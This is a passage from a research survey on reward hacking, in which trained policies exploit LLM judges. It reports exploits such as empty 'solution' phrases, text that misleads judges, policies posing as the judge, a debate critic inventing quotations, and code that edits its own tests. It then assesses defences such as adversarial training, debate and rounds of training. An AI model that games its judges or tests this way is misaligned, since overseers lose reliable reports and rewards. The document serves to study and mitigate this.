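where $N=256$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the share that show the pattern, and $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts it.

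Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled responses used any of the patterns, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To produce exploitation they could study, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on data in which the patterns replaced some correct answers. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of 33 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which pattern would spread first in only six.

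The judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which runs were vulnerable. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the judge it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate. On difficult problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one run. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had similarly found that model-based checkers of mathematical answers did better than fixed rules in static tests but were easier to exploit in training.

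In the seeded runs, exploitation set in after between 234 and 804 responses containing a pattern had been rewarded. If the same relationship held at the patterns' natural rate, and the judge accepted every instance, exploitation would take very roughly 3,000 to 24,000 steps, or about 0.8 to 6 million responses. This is a long extrapolation from runs of 300 steps, but it suggests that exploits absent from short runs can appear in longer ones.

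Exposure predicts which exploit spreads first better than it predicts which one finally dominates. In three of six later runs with two seeded patterns, the first pattern to spread was replaced by another that the judge accepted more often. This fits the calculation above, where an exploit's starting frequency has a proportional effect and its score has an exponential one. A common exploit has an early advantage, but a rarer one with a better score can overtake it if the policy still samples the rarer one.

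Rare judge errors also matter more on hard problems. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems the original policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. If only one response in a group of eight is rewarded, GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the weight it would have if half the group were rewarded. On a hard problem, an exploit the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response, so even a rare error can provide most of the training signal.

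Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, known patterns and short answers that a program could verify. Larger policies writing longer responses might find exploits that nobody has listed, and researchers cannot calculate exposure for those in advance.

### How offline training can still learn exploits

An exploit in the fixed data can spread beyond the stored examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) collected 15,599 solutions to a coding task from OpenAI's o4-mini model, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, for instance by changing the code that checked them. A policy would learn from these solutions by imitation, not from preference pairs, but a judge with the same flaw as the tests would label them as good. Lyu and colleagues report that this small share was enough for the cheating to return in later reinforcement learning. So offline training can also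 prepare a policy to exploit a judge used later.

DPO can also make responses that are missing from the data more likely, because its loss does not determine their probability. In a small simulation from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), DPO and two related methods assigned probability to unseen sequences even after training on a single preference.

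This drift can produce bad responses, including ones the judge would have overrated, but the judge's mistake doesn't cause it. In online training, a high score for an exploit makes the policy more likely to repeat it. In offline training, the policy would have to reach an unseen exploit by accident or because the exploit resembles the chosen responses. That resemblance could be strong if the exploit exaggerates a bias in the labels, such as a preference for confident claims.

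### When the exploitable errors are common

Online training can tolerate many errors if they don't follow a pattern that the policy can learn. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that noisy rewards mainly affect how fast the policy learns, as long as the rewards still favour correct answers overall.

Frequent errors that follow a pattern can do a lot of harm. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school math problems using judges that were given the policy's solution but not the correct answer. When a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's approval rate on new problems rose from 68% to 100%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed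 at 33%. The wrong answers the judges approved were mostly fluent solutions with a setup or arithmetic error.

These errors were not rare. Even before training, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at a threshold that accepted 80% of correct ones. Plausible wrong answers were part of the policy's normal output, so it could trigger these errors without searching for an unusual response.

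Average accuracy was more informative here. Wang measured how often each judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and judges that did so more often tended to be fooled less by the end. The correlation was −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy, with a wide margin of error. Larger judges within each family were also fooled less, although judges of similar size from different families varied greatly. Average accuracy can therefore help a developer compare judges whose main weakness is common errors, but it doesn't bound the harm a rare error can cause.

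### A judge whose exploits also fooled the gold judge

The experiments so far used short answers that a program could check, or small policies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), based on work done at Meta, studied open-ended requests at a larger scale. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The gold judge scored about 164,000 stored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to train smaller judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

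One group of judges learned to give a score directly, while the other learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and scores and then through reinforcement learning. A pool of language models had written the stored responses before this training began. The researchers measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

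The judges then supplied the rewards for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on requests that the judges had not seen. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 further requests.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell, and every policy showed severe exploitation by the end. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the highest possible training scores, but the gold judge's scores kept rising. These results alone would suggest that reasoning judges solve the problem.

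Gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The researchers read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found the same exploit throughout. The policy avoided the user's task and added text that misled the judge about what a good response would be. The exploit also fooled the gold judge.

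By step 700, the training judge had scored at least 700,000 responses, about six times the 120,000 in a dataset of 60,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the original Llama model wrote anything like the exploit, so we can't compare the run directly with the calculation above. But the late, sudden improvement is what we would expect if the policy needed many attempts to find an exploit and then learned it quickly.

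The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on difficult technical requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests, close to the scores of OpenAI's o3. It too had learned to write misleading text, even though its training judge had agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs.

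Liu and colleagues tried several changes that might have prevented exploitation:

- **Larger judges.** Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline and usually gave a higher peak in the gold score, but the policies still exploited all of them.
- **KL penalties.** The researchers tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. Exploitation looked similar at every weight.
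- **Rubrics.** The gold judge wrote specific criteria for each request, which raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies still exploited it.
- **Revised prompts.** The gold judge's original instructions already warned against responses designed to win a high score. Several revisions aimed at this particular exploit still failed to make the gold judge detect it.

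The size of the scoring range makes the KL penalty's failure less surprising. GRPO divides score differences by their spread within a group, so its penalty weight is not directly comparable to $\beta$ in the formula. But if that spread were one point, a weight of 0.1 would correspond to $\beta=0.1$, and a three-point lead would multiply an exploit's odds by about ten trillion. That penalty could slow the policy's movement towards the exploit but would hardly affect where training ended.

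Across the judges, agreement on stored responses was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

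The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement but led to opposite gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that a high gold score requires access to the gold judge's reasoning. This may be because a judge that imitates this reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so an exploit that works on the small judge is more likely to work on the large one. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

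The result also affects how to read other experiments that use a gold judge, including several described earlier. The gold judge may share the training judge's weaknesses, so a rising gold score is weaker evidence of improvement unless someone reads the responses. A falling score is still good evidence that training did harm.

The study trained all its policies online, so it cannot show that offline training would have avoided the exploit. A direct test would have the same judges label a fixed set of responses from the original Llama model, train a policy on those labels with DPO, and have people compare it with the online policies. If the original model very rarely produced the exploit, the fixed set would probably contain few examples or none. The comparison should also include the online policies at their best point, before exploitation sets in, because an online run that stops in time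 could still produce a better policy than offline training with the same judge.

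## Ways to make a judge harder to exploit

Liu and colleagues tried remedies for exploitation, but none stopped it. Developers can also change the examples a judge is trained on, or give it more information when it scores a response. These changes have let online training run longer before it does harm, but they do little to improve the labels in a fixed dataset.

### Training the judge on known exploits

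A judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were the same short phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it, and the judge accepted about 90% of all its responses as correct.

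The run used 30,000 questions with four responses each, so the policy found this exploit within 120,000 responses. It was probably easy to find because ordinary solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the policy only had to stop early.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 responses that the 72-billion-parameter model had marked as right or wrong, a dataset other researchers had used to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them, and added only the first sentence of each solution to the dataset, marked as wrong. They then trained new judges on all 180,000 examples.

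They tested the judges on five sets of questions with ten empty responses, which were either punctuation marks or opening phrases. None appeared in the added examples. The table shows how often each judge accepted the empty responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set. The last column gives agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

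| Judge | Average error | Worst error | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, used in the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with the 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

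The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because those judges differ only in the added examples. Adding the truncated answers cut the average error from 1.1% to 0.1%. Most of the difference from the 72-billion-parameter judge arose because the smaller model accepted far fewer empty responses to begin with, and ordinary training as a judge removed most of its remaining errors.

The added examples seem to have taught the judge to reject a whole class of exploit. The examples were all first sentences of solutions, but the new judge also rejected punctuation marks and single words in several languages. A list of banned phrases would not achieve this, because new exploits are quick to find. Zhao and colleagues found some by searching 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar to the known phrases, and GPT-4o accepted one of them on 50% of the problems in a school mathematics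 set.

However, the class covers only responses that don't attempt a solution and leaves out the fluent solutions with a setup or arithmetic error that fooled Wang's judges. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy with the repaired judge, so their results don't show which weakness a policy would exploit next.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies on open-ended writing tasks after a similar repair. They retrained a reward model on behaviours it had wrongly rewarded in earlier runs, but policies still exploited the retrained model. A judge can learn from examples to recognise an empty answer, but an open-ended task probably offers a policy many other ways to raise its score.

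Zhao and colleagues also reduced the error by leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. They suspect that large judges who see the question solve it themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Without the question, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on the school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. Judges often need to see open-ended questions to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

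More deliberation did not reliably reduce errors. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the large judge's average error to 50.9% but raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Adding the truncated answers would make little difference for offline training. The judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses was 0.91 without them and 0.90 with them, and a stored dataset rarely contains responses that stop after one phrase. Adding truncated answers could matter more if a developer stores only the highest-scored of many candidates.

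### Searching for exploits before policy training

Zhao and colleagues could write their extra examples only because a failed run had revealed the exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a separate policy to find exploits in advance. The search needs two reward models. One is the judge that the developer wants to repair, with score $r_1$, and the other, with score $r_2$, provides a second opinion. After rescaling both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the researchers train the searching policy to maximize

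$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the judge gives to the starting policy's responses to the same request. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, so the searching policy gains most from responses that the second model scores very low.

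Suppose $\lambda=10$ and the judge overrates text without punctuation. If such a response scores 2 with the judge and −2 with the second model, the searching policy gets a reward of $2+20=22$. A good response that scores 2 with both models gets it only $2-20=-18$. The search therefore moves towards responses on which the models disagree.

Both parts of the objective are necessary. In an experiment with a gold judge, 92.9% of the search's attacks succeeded, meaning the judge scored the response above average while the gold judge scored it far below average. The success rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

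Bukharin and colleagues tested the search on three public reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Human annotators compared 50 pairs for each model and agreed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of them. Ordinary policy training against the same models produced such pairs only 18% to 24% of the time. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

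The repair takes several steps:

1. The researchers keep the exploits on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
2. They pair each exploit with an ordinary response that the judge scores above average, and label the exploit as the rejected response. No person labels these pairs.
3. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and train a new judge from scratch.
4. They run the search again on the new judge.

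After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs gave worse policies, perhaps because the exploits were so similar that the judge overfitted to them.

Policies trained with the repaired judge stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional judge. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit of the repair is that developers have longer to stop training before it makes the policy worse than it was at the start. These runs were also short. With a conventional judge, the best policy came after about 80 steps, while the exploit Liu and colleagues discovered spread only after 700 or more.

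The search roughly triples the compute required. Training a conventional judge and then a policy took 224 GPU-hours. Each round of the search added a policy run (192 hours) and a new judge (32 hours), so two rounds brought the total to 672 GPU-hours.

### Flaws that both reward models share

The search can't find an exploit that fools both models, because its objective penalizes high scores from the second model. If a flattering response scores 3 with the judge and 3 with the second model, the searching policy receives a reward of $3-30=-27$, less than it would for almost any ordinary response. The repair can even preserve such a flaw, because a flattering response may score well enough to become the chosen response in a new training pair.

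Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss a response that every model overrates. In their gold-judge experiment, the two reward models were trained on the same labels in different random orders, so both would have picked up any consistent bias in those labels. A second model from another developer, trained on other data, should share fewer flaws with the first.

Exploits of one public model mostly failed on the others, but this is weak evidence that shared flaws are uncommon, because the search selects for exploits that don't transfer. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked two of the models, they used the third as the second opinion, so the search kept only exploits that the third model scored low. Liu and colleagues found misleading text that fooled the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1, three models from two developers. Bukharin and colleagues' search would probably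 have missed this text if it had used any two of those models.

The repair can also teach the judge to reject a good response if the second model underrates it. For two of the public models, in about a fifth of the pairs, annotators did not confirm that the supposed exploit was the worse response. At that rate, about 200 of the 1,000 new labels would be wrong or arbitrary. Having people check 1,000 pairs would be a modest expense compared with the extra 448 GPU-hours.

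Bukharin and colleagues advise against relying on a simpler use of two models, which is to subtract their disagreement from the reward during policy training. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality among the responses that the search produced, but almost none among ordinary responses (−0.05). It is therefore useful for finding extreme errors, but subtracting it mostly adds noise to the scores of ordinary responses.

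Adversarial training removes exploits that nobody had already identified, but it does not guarantee that a class of exploit is gone. When the search stops succeeding, there may still be exploits that it cannot reach or that the second model cannot recognise. The training also does little for ordinary judgments. The judge's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so its labels on a fixed dataset would hardly change. A developer training offline might gain more from reading the exploits, since they suggest which stored pairs to check, such as those with missing punctuation or repeated requests.

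### Giving the judge an opponent's critique

A judge that overlooks an error in a solution may recognise it when somebody points it out. In debate training, a critic tries to convince the judge that the policy's response is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is online training with a language model as the judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

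In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward $r$ is the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same model also acts as a critic and writes a short critique of the solution. The judge reads both before voting. The solver receives $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$, so each gains only when the other loses. Training improves both roles, but the developer eventually uses only the solver.

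With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Debate reached a peak of 74.7%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The gain of two points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate. That may matter more, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

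The baseline policy learned to add comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solutions from late in debate training did not contain such comments, although nobody had told the critic to look for them. Because the critic learns alongside the solver, debate can work against exploits that the developer has not anticipated. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn gave no improvement over the baseline.

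Some of the added stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. By any given step, the debating solver therefore had less chance to learn either mathematics or exploits. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, but comparing debate with a baseline at the same learning rate would be a fairer test of how long debate delays exploitation.

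The 45% is also uncertain because it rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and only one run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

Two changes to the judge's task failed to make it harder to exploit. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. Online DPO may have the same problem, since it needs the judge to pick a winner from each pair. The other change made the policy write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. This lowered peak accuracy, and the policy later exploited the judge more severely.

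### The critic's exploits

Debate also gives the critic a reason to manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. One likely reason is low reward variance, since correct and incorrect solutions earn nearly the same reward when the critic almost always wins.

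The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized those that exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. These limits kept the game balanced, but they may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge unless there is a restriction like this.

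The limits did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it used bold type, capital letters and complaints about the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers discard its text after training. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whatever the facts, but a critic that wins by using capital letters does not help the judge find errors.

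A weaker judge made both problems worse. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the baseline policy exploited it sooner, and the critic invented quotations that often persuaded it. With this weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critique in an extra turn brought accuracy almost up to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The extra turn had no benefit with the normal judge.

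Debate can tolerate some manipulation. In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead it. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was still the easier way for the solver to win. That may not hold for tasks such as giving advice, where a persuasive answer can be much easier to write than a good one.

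For offline labels, a developer could generate a critique of each stored response and show it to the judge, though the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues cite Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's finding that critiques without debate training help only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong. If a developer has such a critic, it may be simpler to use it as the judge. In a separate DeepMind experiment where the true answers were known, a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdict, but made slow progress when it had to convince a fixed judge of the truth.

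### Updating the judge during policy training

Another remedy is to update the judge during training, as the policy changes. *WebRL*, a method for training agents that use websites, trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts. *CoRe* (2026) does the same for video generation, repeatedly refitting the reward model on the generator's latest samples. This addresses the judge's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar responses, but the labels in the new training data must still identify the bad ones.

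*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a judge that learn together may settle on a better-hidden form of exploitation. It also concludes that judges need human preference data from outside this loop, because self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), which discusses *WebRL*, says keeping a judge robust during long training is still an open problem.

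Baldo and colleagues update the reward without retraining the reward model. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses every five training steps, together with their scores. It looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty. A second language model then checks every new response against the current list of penalties. The reward becomes

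$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.5\,k_t(x,y),$$

where $k_t(x,y)$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the response. The method drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any longer.

They tested the method for 200 steps on replies to counselling patients and on short stories, using a separate benchmark for each task to estimate true quality.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
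|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Short stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score on both tasks, so they seem to have done more than delay the decline. Quality still fell after its peak, but by less than half as much as with the reward model alone. Some of that fall may be noise, because the best of many checkpoints will usually look a little better than it is.

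Dynalize responds only once an exploit has begun to spread. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered it. The rules for adding penalties make some delay inevitable. Each check uses 32 responses to 16 requests, and the model must find a behaviour in responses to at least two of the requests. A check has about a 4% chance of meeting this condition if the behaviour appears in a random 1% of responses, and about an 84% chance if it appears in 10%. This delay is tolerable for a habit like starting with "Okay", but less so for an exploit that does serious harm the first few times it appears.

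Dynalize can remove exploits that nobody listed in advance, but it deals with them one at a time and depends on a language model detecting them. Both the model that writes the penalties and the one that applies them might fail to detect a persuasive exploit. The method adds a moderate amount of computation. At 512 responses per step, a 200-step run needs about 100,000 penalty checks but only about 40 background searches for new behaviours.

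The discovered penalties could also help offline training. A developer could treat them as a list of possible biases, test the judge for each one and relabel the affected pairs. But some of the behaviours are harmful only when the policy repeats them. By the end of training with the reward model alone, almost every short story contained the word "galactic", whatever the request. One such story may be good, and a judge that labels each pair separately would have no reason to reject it.

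## What developers give up and gain by exposing the judge less

Repairing a judge delays exploitation but doesn't rule it out, so some developers also limit how many of the policy's new responses the judge scores. They can train offline, train in rounds or end the online stage early. Offline training loses the most quality. In a 2025 comparison, it improved the policy about half as much as online training did.

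### The quality gap with the same judge

Some early evidence for online training came from comparisons that also changed the judge, such as the 2024 test of online DPO by Guo and colleagues. Human raters preferred the online policy for helpfulness in 59% of comparisons and the offline policy in 20%. For harmlessness, they preferred the online policy in 60% and the offline policy in 4%.

How well online DPO did against offline DPO depended heavily on the size of the PaLM 2 model that judged the online policies. On summarization, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with the large judge, 47% with a smaller one, and 36% with one the same size as the policy. The length of the run also mattered, because the offline policy was ahead for roughly the first 4,000 steps.

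In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same judge for offline and online training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For open-ended chat, they used 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each request formed a pair. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one.

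The researchers varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generated the responses. They did this at every step in online training and never in offline training, so the offline policy learned only from its starting model's responses. They also tested updates every 5, 10 or 100 steps, which is a form of training in rounds. They used the DPO loss in every setting and also ran GRPO online.

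The chat results below come from two benchmarks, length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two GPT-4 models as evaluators. Two column labels in the paper's main chat table seem to be swapped, so the labels here follow its second table, which repeats some of the same scores.

| Training on chat | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
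|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Rounds of 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Rounds of 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The mathematics results are accuracies on three sets of problems.

| Training on mathematics | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
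|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Rounds of 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Rounds of 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model on six of the seven measures, but only 24% on the seventh, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o. The gap appears even in mathematics, where the verdicts are almost always right, so better labels would not close it. In the DeepMind experiment, offline training also fell behind, even with the gold judge's own labels.

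The chat gap probably overstates the difference in real quality. Responses grew longer during online training and training in rounds because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the version of each policy with the best length-adjusted score, which limits that bias but not others. The evaluators were also language models, and Liu and colleagues found misleading text in their policies' responses that scored very well on Arena-Hard.

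Two comparisons in the paper add to this doubt. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scored 43.5. The online policy's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, a decline that the chat scores did not reflect. The policy may have lost skills that the chat requests rarely used. The paper does not report the offline chat policy's mathematics accuracy, so it does not show that online training in particular caused the loss.

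In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) question whether offline training itself is responsible for the whole gap, since most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and similar losses. They prove that, under mild assumptions, these losses can't improve the policy on requests where the reference model does badly without making it worse where the reference model was already ideal. Their replacement loss raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 16.7% to 20.3%. The gain suggests that a better loss could narrow the gap, but they did not compare their method with online training.

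### What the judge does in each round

In each round of training, the judge only has to rank responses that already exist, as in offline training. It doesn't need to be right about what the policy writes by the end of the round until it labels the next set of responses.

The number of rounds determines how much this helps. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat for 1,500 steps, which would take 300 rounds of five steps or 150 rounds of ten, too many for anyone to inspect the labels by hand each time. With 100-step rounds, chat training was too unstable at their settings. Their chat results therefore show that the generator can lag slightly behind the policy, but not that a few carefully checked rounds would do as well as online training. The mathematics results are more encouraging, since 100-step rounds matched online training.

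With only a few rounds, a developer can check the labels before they affect the policy. People can relabel a random sample of the new pairs and read the highest-scored responses. They can also compare features such as length between rounds, because a sudden increase may mean the policy is exploiting the judge. If the labels fail the check, the developer still has the previous policy and can repair the judge before trying again.

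Disagreement between judges can help developers choose which pairs to label. One procedure in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains several reward models from different random starting points. At each iteration, it samples up to 200 records of the current policy's behaviour, adds some from a trusted reference policy and forms every pair. It requests labels for the pairs on which the reward models disagree most, then updates all the models. Because 200 new records alone would make 19,900 pairs, labelling only a selection saves a lot of work.

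The procedure was designed for agents whose behaviour is recorded as a sequence of actions, but the same selection would work for written responses. Like the adversarial search described earlier, it would miss an exploit that all the judges overrate, so a developer who uses the procedure should also have people label some randomly chosen pairs.

### How exploits build up between rounds

Rounds don't necessarily weaken the pressure on the judge. Many developers use the latest policy as the reference model for the next round, which means that the KL penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model. If every round uses the same judge and reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

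$$\pi_k(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Three rounds at a given $\beta$ thus lead to the same place as one run with $\beta$ three times smaller.

Suppose that one response in 10,000 is an exploit, that the judge scores exploits one point above everything else, and that $\beta=0.2$. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^5$, or about 148. Exploits make up 1.5% of responses after the first round, 69% after the second and 99.7% after the third.

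The pause after the first round lets developers check for exploits. A random sample of 400 responses from the original model has a 4% chance of containing one. A sample of the same size from the policy after one round would contain about six, and someone who reads all 400 has a good chance of noticing them before further training makes them common. This works only if the reader recognises the exploit as bad, and misleading text that fools several language models might also fool a hurried person.

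Real rounds also use a limited number of labels, so, like any fixed dataset, they usually won't contain very rare exploits unless the developer samples many candidates and stores the highest-scored one.

Keeping the original reference model in every round would limit the build-up, because the optimum would stay the same regardless of the number of rounds. But when Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model unchanged during online DPO on mathematics, responses were more likely to become extremely short and accuracy was lower. A developer may therefore have to choose between a stable run and a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

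### NVIDIA's argument for a few offline rounds

In their NVIDIA study, Sun and colleagues call fully online training vulnerable to reward hacking and recommend repeated offline rounds as a compromise. They expect far less reward hacking with this approach because it usually takes fewer than ten rounds, and lower costs because the responses can be generated in parallel.

For the first half of this argument, they cite the online training described earlier, in which the policy exploited the weaker judge. That evidence is good, but none of that training was done in rounds. Sun and colleagues tested rounds only with labels from the gold judge, so these results can't show whether rounds reduce exploitation.

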